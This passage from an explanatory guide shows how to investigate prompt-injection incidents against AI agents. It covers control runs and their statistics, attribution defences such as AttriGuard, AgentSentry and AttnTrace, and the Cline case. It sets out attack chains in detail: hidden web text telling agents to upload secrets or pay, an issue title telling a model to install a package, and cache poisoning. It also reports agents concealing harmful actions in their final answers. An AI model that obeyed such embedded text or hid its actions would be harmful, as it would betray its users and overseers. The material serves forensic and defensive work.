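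One control page may not be enough, because the instruction to upload the file could have come from a setup note in the repository. To test this, the investigator could make a third version of the page that mentions the address but contains no instruction. If the agent uploads the file as often with this version as with the original, the instruction came from somewhere else.

### What counts as a success

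Researchers usually score the agent's behavior by checking its environment, because its closing message is not useful for scoring. AgentDojo (Debenedetti et al., 2024), a set of test tasks, puts an agent in a simulated workplace that includes email and a bank account. A short program then checks whether the workplace has changed as the attacker wanted, for instance whether a transfer to the attacker's account has gone through.

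An agent may also start on the attacker's task and not finish it. WASP, a 2025 test of web-browsing agents by Evtimov and colleagues, therefore scored starting and finishing separately. Attacks diverted the agents at least partly in up to 86% of cases, but the agents often failed to complete the attacker's task. The same agents can look easy to hijack or fairly safe, depending on which score is used.

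In the invented case, the colleague should record whether the agent opened the secrets file, whether it tried to send the file, and whether the stand-in server received it. If she counted only arrivals and the test network accidentally blocked the server, she would conclude that the payload did nothing. She should also count uploads to any outside address, as one of the experiments below shows.

### Why one run is not enough

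A model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software running it normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same context can therefore lead to an upload in one run and an ordinary bug fix in the next. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token, but hosted models can still give different answers because tiny differences in arithmetic can change one token and everything after it. A test at zero would also differ from the incident if the original agent ran at a higher temperature.

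The model may also change, because a vendor can put a new version behind the same name without telling customers. The colleague should ask for a fixed version, if the vendor offers one, and compare results from the beginning and end of the test.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, show that a single run can be very misleading. They reran successful attacks on the same models, and many failed the second time, although at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models.

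A payload that works in 5% of runs has a 36% chance of never working in 20 runs. An investigator would need 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once.

### Working the numbers

Suppose she does 20 runs with the payload and 20 control runs. The agent uploads the secrets in 14 of the payload runs and none of the control runs.

Fisher's exact test gives the probability of such a lopsided result if the payload made no difference. In that case, 14 of the 40 runs would have ended in an upload anyway, and all 14 would have been in the payload group by chance. There are 23,206,929,840 ways to pick 14 runs out of 40, and in 38,760 of them all 14 are payload runs. The one-sided p-value is therefore 38,760 / 23,206,929,840, which is about 0.0000017, or one in 600,000, so she can rule out chance as an explanation.

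The agent may still sometimes upload secrets without the payload. If it did so in 14% of runs, it would have about a 5% chance of completing 20 control runs without an upload (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05), so the 95% upper bound for the control rate is about 14%. At that rate, an upload would be only about five times as likely with the payload (70% against 14%). Of the 70 uploads in 100 payload runs, up to 14 might have happened anyway, and one in five is too many if somebody's job depends on the answer.

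More control runs bring the bound down quickly:

| Control runs, none with an upload | 95% upper bound for the control rate | How much likelier an upload is with the payload, at that bound | Uploads in payload runs that might have happened anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 5 times | up to 20% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 14 times | up to 7% |
| 120 | 2.5% | 28 times | up to 4% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 70 times | up to 1.4% |

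The table assumes that the payload's true success rate is 70%. With 14 successes in 20 runs, the true rate could be as low as about 49%, which would reduce the factor in the last row from 70 to about 50. That is still large, so once the payload has clearly worked, it makes sense to use most of the remaining budget for control runs.

### An experiment with control runs

Lan and colleagues at eBay used control runs in their study of link previews. Their agent ran on qwen2.5:7b, a small open model, and was given the same request every time, to summarise a page. The researchers put sensitive data, such as an API key, in the agent's context, and placed an instruction in the page to send that data to a server they controlled. They varied where the instruction appeared (the title, the description, the body or the link text), whether the agent reached the page directly or through redirects, and whether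 the instruction was to send the data whole or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times.

The researchers counted an attack as successful if the receiving server got at least one request, which happened in 423 of the 480 runs (88.1%). Attacks succeeded in 238 of the 240 runs where the payload contained instructions to send the whole secret, and in 185 of the 240 where it contained instructions to send pieces of it. In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's final answer gave no sign of what it had done.

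An agent can contact the server without leaking any of the secret. In the runs where the payload contained instructions to send the secret in pieces, the first request included part of it only 26% of the time.

In 120 control runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted the server, but those pages presumably didn't contain the server's address, so it had almost no way of doing so. The result of the calculation above, that contact is at least 35 times likelier with the payload, is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Lan and colleagues conclude that data leaves only when an injection succeeds. Their control runs support this only for that one server, and would not have detected an agent that sent the key somewhere else by mistake. The colleague should therefore count uploads to any outside address. If she counted only those to the "diagnostics" server, her control runs would almost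 automatically show none.

The researchers also tested defences, with 30 runs for each. The results are a warning to anyone who rebuilds an agent from memory:

| Change to the agent | Runs in which it tried to contact the server | Runs in which the server got a request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 |
| System prompt forbids following web content | 20 | 20 |
| Markers around the web content | 30 | 30 |
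| Both of these | 17 | 17 |
| Network allows only approved addresses | 30 | 0 |

A short security policy in the system prompt prevented a third of the attacks, so an investigator who omitted or added such a line could get a very different result from the original agent's. The difference between 20 and 17 is small enough to be chance. In the last row, counting only arrivals would hide a complete hijacking of the model.

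In another odd result, the number of attempts fell from 30 to zero when a filter blocked outgoing requests with random-looking strings. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids such strings when the filter is on. But the filter works outside the model, so it could hardly have affected the model's behavior before the first attempt. The two sets of runs may have differed in some other way, or the researchers may have counted attempts differently.

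The 88.1% figure does not indicate how often other agents would obey, because the secret was already in the context, the system prompt did little more than explain how to call tools, and the model was small. Lan and colleagues call this setup favourable to the attacker. They also argue that more capable models might be easier to hijack because they follow instructions better, but the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran found a weak tendency for more capable models to be harder to hijack, which could be due to chance.

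### Zscaler's test of two live sites

Lan and colleagues used their own payloads in their experiment. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a test with two sites the company found on the open web.

The first site is close to the invented case. It poses as the documentation for a Python library called requests-secure-v2, and its operator filled it with search terms so that it would appear in searches for help with an error. Off-screen text tells AI agents to fix the error by buying a $3 developer licence. The page's metadata, which is meant for search engines, repeats this and adds a card payment link. The page also has code for sending about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency, to the operator's wallet.

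Zscaler built an agent that could browse the web and make payments, and ran it in a sandbox with no real money and no spending limit. In the system prompt, Zscaler instructed the agent to help developers with coding problems and to choose its own tools. Zscaler tested 26 models this way, and four paid: Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.2 90B Vision, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash.

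This is good evidence that a page from the open web can get an agent to spend money, but weaker evidence that the hidden text was responsible. A person who opens the site in a browser also sees a demand for payment, with the same card and cryptocurrency options. An agent could have paid in response to that visible demand, as a careless developer might. Control runs with the hidden text removed and the visible demand left in place would have helped separate the two explanations, but Zscaler reports none. It also doesn't report how many times it ran each model. If it ran each one once, some of the 22 that didn't pay might well have paid on another attempt.

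The second site imitates DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Its hidden text tells models to treat the fake address as the official one. Here Zscaler removed the payment tools and asked the same 26 models which addresses they would trust, with different amounts of other information:

| What the model had to go on | Models that accepted the fake site |
|---|---|
| The real DeBank site as well | None |
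| Other web sources, but not the real site | One (GPT-5.4) |
| Only the fake site | One (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |

Zscaler concludes that a trusted reference helps. This is plausible, since a model that has the real site can compare it with the fake, but the evidence is weak because the difference between none and one out of 26 could easily be chance. A model's answer may still depend on what else is in its context, so a replication has to restore that context too.

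Outside the sandbox, the only visible payments went to the wallet, and they were larger than the page asked for. Zscaler thinks the operator may have used the same address in earlier schemes. The wallet therefore contains no sign that the page ever worked on a real agent, though somebody could have paid by card without outsiders being able to tell. Amit Banker of Zscaler told SC Media that the small price may be deliberate, to avoid fraud alerts and stay within typical agents' spending limits.

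The only payments by agents that Zscaler reports were in its own sandbox, yet it writes that its tests demonstrate "measurable real-world impact". An AI-generated entry in an OECD incident database, *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), goes further and says that the campaigns caused agents to make unauthorised payments, "resulting in financial losses".

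### A large test, and what it can tell an investigator

Dziemian and colleagues' figures come from a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan with several AI companies and government institutes. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models from 2025 in 41 scenarios. In each scenario, an agent was partway through a task such as sorting email or fixing code, and the participant wrote the text that appeared in one place in the material it was reading. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded, with rates by model ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

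In most of the scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if a program found that the agent had taken the harmful action and a language model judged that the final answer concealed it. The headline rates are therefore lower than the rates of harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in about half of those. The 16% figure is more relevant to the colleague, whose secrets would be exposed whether or not the agent concealed the action.

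The page may have hijacked the agent even if the model resists 99.5% of attacks on average. That average covers thousands of different texts, most of which never work, but the few that do may work often, as the repeated attacks did. Investigators can learn how often this particular paragraph works on this particular agent only by doing their own runs.

If the original model is no longer available and the investigator has to test a different one, how much she learns depends on which model is stronger. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from the competition on other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. So if a strong substitute follows the payload, a weaker original probably would have followed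 it too, but she learns very little about a strong original by testing a weak substitute that follows it.

Even a newer version of the same model can be a poor substitute for the original. The same attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. Settings may also matter, since Kimi K2 followed 35% of the attacks without reasoning mode and 30% with it.

These rates are probably higher than those that real attackers achieve. Participants could read the agent's conversation in advance and knew which action they had to trigger, while an attacker with a web page normally has to guess both. The paper calls its results an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the organisers have repeated the competition several times since, most recently in August 2026, and mentions a new bounty for attacks on agents in production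 harnesses, the software that customers use. The bounty's results should be more useful to investigators, because the first competition simulated some of the tools' replies.

### When a replication works, and when it fails

If the agent uploads the secrets in 14 of 20 runs with the attacker's paragraph and in none of 300 control runs, the replication shows that the paragraph can cause the upload, but not that it did so in the original incident. A build script might have sent the file before the model read the page, and the page would still hijack the agent in later tests. The replication has to be combined with a trace showing that the paragraph reached the model before the upload, and with a process log linking the upload to the model's tool call. With all three, another explanation would be hard to defend.

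The result also applies only to the version of the page she tested. If the saved copy dates from the next morning, she still needs separate evidence that the instructions were on the page when the agent fetched it.

A failed replication is harder to interpret than a successful one, because the setup can be wrong in many ways. The vendor may have changed the model. The test may lack a note from an earlier session that made the payload sound reasonable. In a two-stage attack, the page with the second part may have disappeared. The model may also detect that the secrets are fake and respond as if the test were an exercise.

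Even a perfect copy of the setup may fail to reproduce the upload by chance. If none of 20 payload runs ends in an upload, the payload could still work up to 14% of the time, by the same arithmetic as before. A rate that low can still explain an incident, because incidents are not a random sample of an agent's runs. If agents at 500 companies read the page and the payload worked on 1% of them, about five companies would lose their secrets, and those five would be the ones investigating. For the page to be the cause, uploads must be even rarer without the payload, and demonstrating such a small difference can take thousands of runs.

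If the investigator gets no uploads, she should first test the setup with an instruction she knows the model will follow, such as a user's order to send the file. If that fails too, something in the environment is blocking the action, and her runs can't show whether the page had any effect. If it works, removing other parts of the context piece by piece may reveal what else was involved.

### Access for outside investigators

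An outside investigator of an incident at an AI company depends on what the company will share. After the Hugging Face attack, METR set out what such investigators should get, which The Decoder summarises in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Investigators should be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They should also get complete transcripts or environments, interviews with staff, and a way to search the training data for similar incidents. For the most thorough investigations, METR suggests training models with parts of the data removed, to learn what those parts contributed.

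To investigate the attack, Wijk and colleagues from METR spent six days at OpenAI, where they worked from the agents' transcripts and spoke with nine researchers. They couldn't search OpenAI's infrastructure data themselves, but the company gave them further datasets when they asked. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked the method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

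The investigators could not run the research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. Locking the model away was a reasonable way to contain it after it had helped break into another company, but doing so ruled out replication with that model. A compromise would be to let investigators run it under supervision on an isolated network.

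Anthropic has since agreed to broader access. The September agreement for METR to investigate Anthropic's own incidents runs for an initial eight weeks and, according to The Straits Times, includes transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Investigators can use these as a rough substitute for control runs, to see how often the models behave in the same way when nothing has gone wrong. In October, Anthropic went further and gave six METR employees access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR may publish its findings without prior approval, apart from limited redactions of information such as customer data and model architecture details.

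Neither arrangement helps an ordinary customer. The colleague can repeat the task only while the vendor offers the model version her agent used, so she should run her tests before the vendor withdraws it.

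## Tracing an action to the text that caused it

Control runs measure how often a page leads to an upload, but they are less suited to finding which of the hundreds of items in a recorded context led to a particular tool call. An investigator who has the full model input from 14:02:05 can look for that item by changing one piece at a time and checking whether the model still makes the call. Researchers call this causal attribution. Most developed it to stop attacks on a running agent, so an investigator has to read their results with some care.

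### Measuring the effect of one piece of text

Split the context C into segments s₁ to sₙ, such as the user's request and each tool result. Let a be the tool call in question, and write p(a | C) for the probability that the model makes that call when it receives C. The effect of segment sᵢ is then:

effect(sᵢ) = log p(a | C) − log p(a | C without sᵢ)

An effect of zero means the call is just as likely without the segment. With natural logarithms, 2.3 means the segment makes the call ten times as likely, and 4.6 means a hundred times. This method is counterfactual attribution, because it compares the real input with one the model never received.

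Suppose that three segments matter in the invented case: the developer's request, a setup note in the repository that also asks for the upload, and the white paragraph. Let a be any upload of the secrets file to an outside address. The probabilities might be:

| Input | Probability of an upload | Effect of the missing segment | How much likelier the segment makes the upload |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three segments | 70% | | |
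| Without the developer's request | 63% | 0.11 | 1.1 times |
| Without the setup note | 35% | 0.69 | 2 times |
| Without the white paragraph | 0.7% | 4.61 | 100 times |

The paragraph has by far the largest effect, but the setup note doubled the risk, and a fair report would mention both.

Instead of deleting the whole paragraph, the investigator can remove only the instruction and keep the address, as in the third version of the page used for replication. If the probability still falls to about 1%, the instruction was responsible for the higher probability.

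Removing one segment at a time fails when the context contains the payload twice. Suppose the agent had also read the paragraph in the library's README file. Removing either copy might lower the probability only from 70% to 68%, a drop of 0.03 in log-probability, so both copies would look harmless. Shapley values, a method from game theory, avoid this by averaging a segment's effect over every order in which the segments could be added. Whichever copy is added first raises the log-probability by 4.58 and the other raises it by 0.03, so each copy gets about 2.3. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of segments, and 20 segments can form more than a million, so in practice researchers estimate the values from a sample.

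Commercial models rarely provide the probability of a whole tool call. An investigator who can still run the model can estimate this probability by running the model repeatedly from the recorded context.

### Re-running a single decision

He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, describe a defence that neutralises text instead of deleting it. It tries to separate tool calls that the user's request supports from calls that fetched content drives. At each step:

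1. The model proposes a tool call, and AttriGuard holds it back.
2. A second language model rewrites everything the tools have returned. It turns code-like structures into sentences, and it changes "You should send the report" to "The text states that the report should be sent".
3. The agent's model receives the same request and the same earlier actions with the rewritten text, and proposes its next call again.
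4. AttriGuard runs the original call if the new proposal contains it. If only the arguments differ, another model judges whether the call fits the user's request. If the tool doesn't appear at all, AttriGuard blocks the call.

The second run repeats the earlier actions exactly. If the agent could choose them again, the runs would diverge for reasons unrelated to the attack, and comparing them would show little about what caused the action.

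AttriGuard stopped all 882 AgentDojo attacks that He and colleagues tested, with four models and four styles of payload. They then gave an automated attacker full knowledge of the defence and 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. It succeeded in four cases on Gemini 2.5 Flash and six on Llama 3.3 70B. In all of these, the goal was to get the agent to visit a certain website, and the attacker had reduced the payload to a hint that more information was available there. The hint contained no command for AttriGuard to neutralise, and an agent might reasonably follow it while doing its task. An investigator using the same test could therefore miss a payload that reads like helpful documentation.

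In *AgentSentry*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested AttriGuard on GPT-4o and got weaker results, with an average of 4.15% of attacks succeeding. They used a different model and a different set of attacks. In the original AttriGuard tests, He and colleagues had also excluded 62 AgentDojo cases that they considered outside the defence's scope, including some where the user tells the agent to do whatever a file says.

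In the retest, AttriGuard intervened in 26% of harmless tasks, which is the more important figure for an investigator. An intervention is therefore at most about four times as likely in an attacked task as in a harmless one. The rate for a single call is lower because a task involves several calls, but one call disappearing when the text is rewritten is still weak evidence of an attack.

AgentSentry, Zhang and colleagues' own defence, saves the agent's state each time a tool returns something. It then re-runs the next decision under four conditions without carrying out any of the proposed calls. In the invented case, the results might be:

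| User's request | Documentation page | Does the model propose the upload? |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | Yes |
| Original | Payload removed | No |
| Replaced by a question about whether the page tries to control the agent | Original | Yes |
| Replaced by the same question | Payload removed | No |

Comparing the first two rows shows that the upload depends on the payload even when the developer's request is present. Comparing the last two tests whether the removed passage caused the action that the question prompted. If both comparisons show a difference, AgentSentry removes the passage and lets the agent continue. It also compares scores across three successive tool results, because an agent may read a payload early and act on it later.

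No attack succeeded against AgentSentry on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo or Qwen3-Max, while average success rates without a defence ranged from 26% to 39%. AgentSentry intervened in 2% to 5% of harmless tasks. The developers ran these tests themselves, on models that are now old, so the results need confirmation.

An investigator who borrows the method should run each condition many times. AgentSentry has to decide quickly and by default runs each condition once, but she has time for hundreds of runs. AgentSentry also sets its scores to zero when the question elicits no controlling text, so a zero may mean that the test didn't apply. She should record those cases separately from those where removing the passage made no difference.

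### Following the model's attention

*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) presents a method designed for investigations after an attack. The investigator gives the model the context and the recorded output, and the method scores each passage in the context by its attention weights. These are numbers inside the model that indicate how much each earlier token contributes as the model processes a new one.

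Averaging attention over a whole passage works poorly because most of it falls on a few tokens, such as full stops. AttnTrace therefore averages only the five highest-scoring tokens in each passage. Several copies of a payload also share attention, which lowers the score of each. To counter this, AttnTrace scores a random 40% of the passages, repeats this 30 times with a new random draw each time, and averages the results.

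In one test, Wang and colleagues planted an instruction to give a wrong answer at five places in texts averaging about 11,000 words. They cut the texts into 100-word passages and asked each method to name the five most responsible:

| Method | Share of named passages with planted text | Share of planted passages found | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one passage at a time | 17% | 13% | 192 |
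| Estimated Shapley values | 68% | 55% | 456 |
| Give the model one passage alone | 94% | 77% | 4 |
| AttnTrace | 99% | 81% | 22 |

Removing one passage at a time did badly, as expected from the README example. It would probably do better with a single copy of the payload. The simple method in the third row came close to AttnTrace in a fifth of the time, but it can miss payloads that work only in combination, such as a note containing a false fact and another containing an instruction to trust the first.

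AttnTrace always returns a fixed number of passages, even if fewer are responsible. When the researchers planted only three copies, 31% of the passages it returned contained no planted text. An investigator should therefore treat the passages as possible causes, then remove them and run the model again. When Wang and colleagues did this, the attack's success rate fell from 77% to 1%.

Companies keep the attention weights of commercial models private, so Wang and colleagues used a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, as a stand-in. When GPT-5 produced the outputs, the stand-in found 92% of the planted passages. They also had GPT-4o-mini review an 18,350-word research paper that contained a hidden instruction to praise it, and the stand-in ranked the passage containing that instruction first.

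These results are useful, but a stand-in can't show what happened inside the original model. The planted instructions also contained the wrong answer word for word, which makes it easy to link the text to the output. In the invented case, a plain search for the upload's address would find the white paragraph just as well as AttnTrace would. AttnTrace would be more valuable for a payload that never names the action it causes, but this test doesn't cover such payloads.

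### Recognising an instruction and acting on it

A model that can tell an embedded command from the user's request may still obey the command. Yu, Xing and colleagues studied this inside open models in *Readable Before Actionable* (2026). A model processes text in layers, and at each layer its internal state is a long list of numbers for every token.

They first trained a simple classifier to predict from these states whether a command was an instruction to carry out or part of a text to summarise. The prompts used the same commands in both roles, with and without quotation marks, so a command's wording alone could not reveal its role. In the strictest test on Qwen 2.5 7B, the classifier scored an instruction above a piece of data 92% of the time. A classifier that used only surface features such as length and punctuation did no better than chance.

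Activation patching means copying part of a model's internal state from one run into another and checking whether the output changes. One experiment used 100 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair needing a weather tool and the other a calculator. Copying only the component of the state that lay along the line between "instruction" and "data" never changed the model's choice of tool at the tested layers up to layer 16, but it changed 82% of choices at layer 18 and 96% at layer 20. Copying everything except that component changed only 4% to 7% of choices at layers 18 to 22.

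The classifier could already detect the distinction at earlier layers, where changing it had little effect on the choice of tool. So neither signs of recognition inside a model nor a written warning about an injection lets an investigator rule out the page as the cause of the action.

Yu and colleagues also edited states during AgentDojo attacks, using a direction they calculated from hijacked and resisted runs. An edit just before the model's next action cut the attacks' success rate from 84% to 31%, while the same edit at a random token left it at 83%. However, an edit that worked on attacks in a test tool's output barely affected attacks through Slack messages or the agent's stored memory.

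Even with full access to a model, patching shows only that editing part of the model's state can change its action. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this does not establish how the unedited model used that part of its state, so patching alone would not show an investigator that the white paragraph caused this upload.

### Influence and authority

A text can have a large effect on an agent's action without being an attack. Suppose the agent fixed a bug by editing the configuration file, as the developer wanted. If removing the real documentation page lowered the probability of that edit from 90% to 3%, the page made the edit 30 times as likely.

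Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) develop this objection in *Influence Is Not Authority* with an example about payments. A user asks an agent to send money to Alice, and the agent looks up her account number with a banking tool. The transfer can't happen without the tool's reply, so the reply has a large influence, but the user still chose the recipient. If the reply contains an instruction to pay Mallory instead and the agent follows it, the payment again depends on the reply, but the user hasn't authorised it. A score that measures only dependence may be similar in both cases.

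To test this, they built 24 matched cases. In each, the action, its purpose and the user's permission stayed the same, and only the source of one necessary value changed, from the user's request to a legitimate tool result. They scored each action by how much support it got from the user's request compared with outside content. They had to reconstruct this score from CausalArmor, another defence, because its code wasn't available.

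Moving the value to the tool made the action look more like an attack in all 24 cases with both scoring models. The average shift was 1.18 points with Llama and 1.01 with Gemma. Replacing the authorised action with an unauthorised one shifted the score by about half as much. A threshold strict enough to avoid flagging any harmless action caught 25% of the unauthorised actions with Llama and 37.5% with Gemma.

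AttriGuard should do better, because its rewriting keeps facts such as account numbers. Yet in Ahad and colleagues' tests it blocked 47% of authorised actions and 36% of unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Its final check was stricter on the unauthorised actions that reached it, but 57.5% of unauthorised actions never reached that check. For those, the re-run proposed exactly the same call, so AttriGuard let it through. The researchers don't claim to know why the re-runs matched so often.

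The researchers constructed the 24 cases for this purpose, so they can't say how common such cases are in practice. Influence scores still have some value. Unauthorised actions scored worse on average, and in a separate test with 14 tasks, AttriGuard cut unauthorised outcomes from 17 in 70 runs to 2 in 70. But the objection still holds, because measuring how strongly a text affected an action can't show whether the user had permitted that action.

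The investigator therefore has to use the request, the system prompt, any standing permissions and any approvals to establish separately what the user authorised. The investigator should check each argument of the call as well as the tool, because the user may have authorised a payment but not that recipient. The rule that automatically approved the upload explains why nothing stopped the call, but it doesn't show that the developer had agreed to send her keys to a stranger.

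| Action | Effect of the page | Did the user authorise it? | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the configuration line | Large | Yes, as part of fixing the build | Normal use of documentation |
| Uploading the secrets | Large | No | Consistent with injection |
| Sending a log to the library's support server, at an address from the page | Large | The log, yes; the address needs checking | Normal use, or an attacker's address |
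| Deleting an unrelated folder | None | No | A model error, or some other text |

Attribution helps least when the user has told the agent to follow a page's instructions. If the developer had written "do whatever the setup page says", the upload would seem to follow from her own request. He et al. exclude such cases because the test can't check whether the page is genuine. The investigator would then have to establish who wrote the page and whether the developer could have meant to include the upload.

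### What each method needs

| Method | Access to the model | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Removing or rewriting segments, including AttriGuard's test | Ability to run the same version; no weights | Full model input before the call |
| AgentSentry's four conditions | The same | The same, with the request and tool results stored separately |
| AttnTrace | Attention weights, from the original model or an open stand-in | Full text of the context and the output |
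| Activation patching | Weights, and software that can edit internal states | Full model input, plus comparison runs |
| Reading the sequence of tool calls | None | Tool-call log |

For most investigators, removing or rewriting segments is the best choice because it needs no more access than an ordinary customer has. If the vendor has withdrawn the model but the full context survives, investigators can run AttnTrace on a substitute model to help choose which passages to examine.

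None of these methods work with only a log of tool calls, because the log lacks the text to remove or trace. The investigator can still look for a trajectory signature, a pattern in the order and type of calls that fits one explanation better than another. For example, this can help distinguish an instruction on the page from memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants a false note in the agent's long-term memory that takes effect in a later session. The page is the more likely source if uploads occur only after the agent fetches it, while a stored note is more likely if uploads also occur in sessions that never fetched the page.

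The log can mislead an investigator about whether an instruction came from the agent's memory or a web page. Many harnesses load memory without a tool call, so a note containing an attacker's instructions may leave no entry in the log. If the note told the agent to wait until it had opened a documentation page, the log would look the same as if the instructions had come from that page. A page could also have planted the note in an earlier session, in which case both explanations are partly right. The investigator can use the log to identify which sessions to examine, but needs the stored notes and the page to determine where the instructions came from.

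### Using a defence's results after an incident

Published success rates for defences are weak evidence of how well they identify causes. Tests count AttriGuard and AgentSentry as successful whenever the attack fails, even if they blocked the call for the wrong reason. Of the tests above, only AttnTrace's measured whether the method identified the right text. A false alarm also does little harm in a defence, perhaps causing a repeated step, but in an investigation it could lead to blaming a website that had no part in the attack.

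In other ways the investigator has an advantage. She already knows which action did the harm, so she can test that call more thoroughly than if she had to test every call quickly. The payload is also fixed, so the attacker can't keep adapting it to her method the way the automated attacker did against AttriGuard.

If the agent was running such a defence at the time, the trace also contains the defence's decisions, and the investigator has to examine them with the same care. In the version of AttriGuard that Ahad and colleagues tested, an intervention could make the software skip its check on the next set of tool calls. This happened to 18 of 168 sensitive calls. An upload that ran with AttriGuard switched on may therefore have passed the check or never been checked, and the investigator has to find out which before she cites the defence as evidence that the user's request explains the call.

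## Incident reports and how much each one proves

Most people can't open another company's execution trace or rerun its agent, so to find out whether attackers hijack agents, they have to read incident reports by victims, vendors, researchers and journalists. In these reports, "attack" may mean a researcher's test, a failed attempt or an actual theft.

### Demonstrations, attempts and successes

CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalogue of security flaws that attackers have used, and federal civilian agencies must fix those flaws by set dates. According to CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a flaw must have a CVE number, a clear remedy and evidence of active exploitation to be listed. CISA counts a flaw as actively exploited when there is "reliable evidence that execution of malicious code was performed by an actor" without the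 system owner's permission.

Active exploitation covers "attempted exploitation and successful exploitation". An attempt counts even if the code never runs, for instance because the target was a honeypot. "Scanning", "Security research of an exploit" and "Proof of Concept" don't count. The attacker must have intended to succeed, and the attack must have happened "in the wild".

These rules are slightly inconsistent, because the definition requires malicious code to have run, but an attempt counts even when it hasn't. They work even less well for prompt injection, because the payload is ordinary text and a model that reads and ignores it has executed nothing. A reasonable adaptation is to count an attempt when someone aims a payload at another person's working agent, and a success when the agent then does something its owner didn't authorise.

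CISA can list a flaw because of failed attempts to exploit it alone, so a listing does not show that anyone was harmed. According to SecurityWeek, CISA also uses commercial threat intelligence that includes honeypot detections.

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, runs ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE (2024) describes new case studies as based on "real-world attacks or realistic red teaming exercises". In a red teaming exercise, a team plays the attacker to test a system. ATLAS labels real attacks as incidents and tests as exercises, so anyone citing a case as a precedent can check which it was.

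Both systems classify the event as a whole. A genuine attack that caused damage can still lack evidence for one of the five links, as the best-known case of 2026 does.

### Cline: damage on record, injection inferred

Cline is an open-source coding agent. From 21 December 2025, its developers used Claude to sort incoming issues, the bug reports and requests that anyone with a GitHub account can post. Claude ran inside a workflow, an automatic task that GitHub runs for a project. The workflow put each issue's title directly into Claude's prompt and let Claude run shell commands.

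The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the danger to Cline on 1 January and got no answer. Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, describes how an attacker could get from an issue title to the tokens that Cline used to publish its software:

1. Post an issue whose title tells the model to install a package. The package runs the attacker's code during installation.
2. Use that code to fill the project's cache, a store of files that its workflows share, with more than 10 GB of junk. GitHub then deletes the older files.
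3. Put altered files in the cache under the names that the nightly release workflow looks for.
4. Wait for that workflow to load the files at about 2 a.m. UTC and run the attacker's code with access to the tokens.

Khan went public on 9 February, and Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes. On 17 February, somebody used a token that still worked to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. That version also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent that Cline's users had not asked for. The release stayed on npm for about eight hours.

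The evidence for this last step is excellent. Cline reports in *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) that it compared the package file by file with the previous release. The main program had the same hash, and only a settings file had changed, with a new version number and a command to install OpenClaw. According to The Hacker News (2026), Microsoft, whose records don't depend on Cline's, also saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

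Rizwan switches to the conditional when he describes the injection, writing that an attacker "could craft an issue title" and "could flood the cache". He never states that anyone did. Cline told Khan on 10 February that it was still reviewing past workflow activity, but the post-mortem includes no log of the model receiving a hostile title or running the command.

Khan found signs that somebody poisoned the cache. Between 31 January and 3 February, several nightly runs failed at a clean-up step without output, which is typical of Cacheract, a tool Khan published for this kind of attack. He wrote that it was "unclear if their initial vector was the issue triage workflow", though he thought that was the most obvious route.

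A few days after the bad release, Bargury found the missing payload in a deleted GitHub issue, which he recovered from GH Archive, a public record of activity on GitHub (*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, 2026). An account called "glthub-actions", with an L in place of the first "i", had opened the issue at 03:51 UTC on 28 January. The title contained an instruction for the model to install a "cline-agent-helper" from a particular commit, a saved version of the code. Five minutes later the account closed the issue and changed the title to "user error". The change would not have affected the model, because the workflow took the title from the event that started it.

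This is strong evidence of placement, from a record that neither Cline nor the attacker controlled. Retrieval and ingestion are very likely, since the workflow was set to run on new issues from any user and insert each issue's title into the prompt. Still, the run could have crashed, or the model could have refused to follow the instructions.

Khan's replication makes it less likely that the model refused. He ran the workflow in a copy of the repository with the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, and published a recorded tool call in which the model installed his test package. He writes that it did so "in all test attempts", but doesn't say how many he made. His title also differed slightly from the attacker's. He reports no control runs, but they would add little because the command contained a long commit ID from the title, which the model could hardly have produced by chance.

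The injection is therefore a well-supported inference. The main reason for caution is that an attacker could also have poisoned the cache by running code in another workflow. The day before the Cline issue, the same account attacked a New Relic test repository with a branch name that the shell would execute as a command, which involves no model. Nobody has published evidence that the account used this method on Cline. A log of the triage run from 28 January could settle the question.

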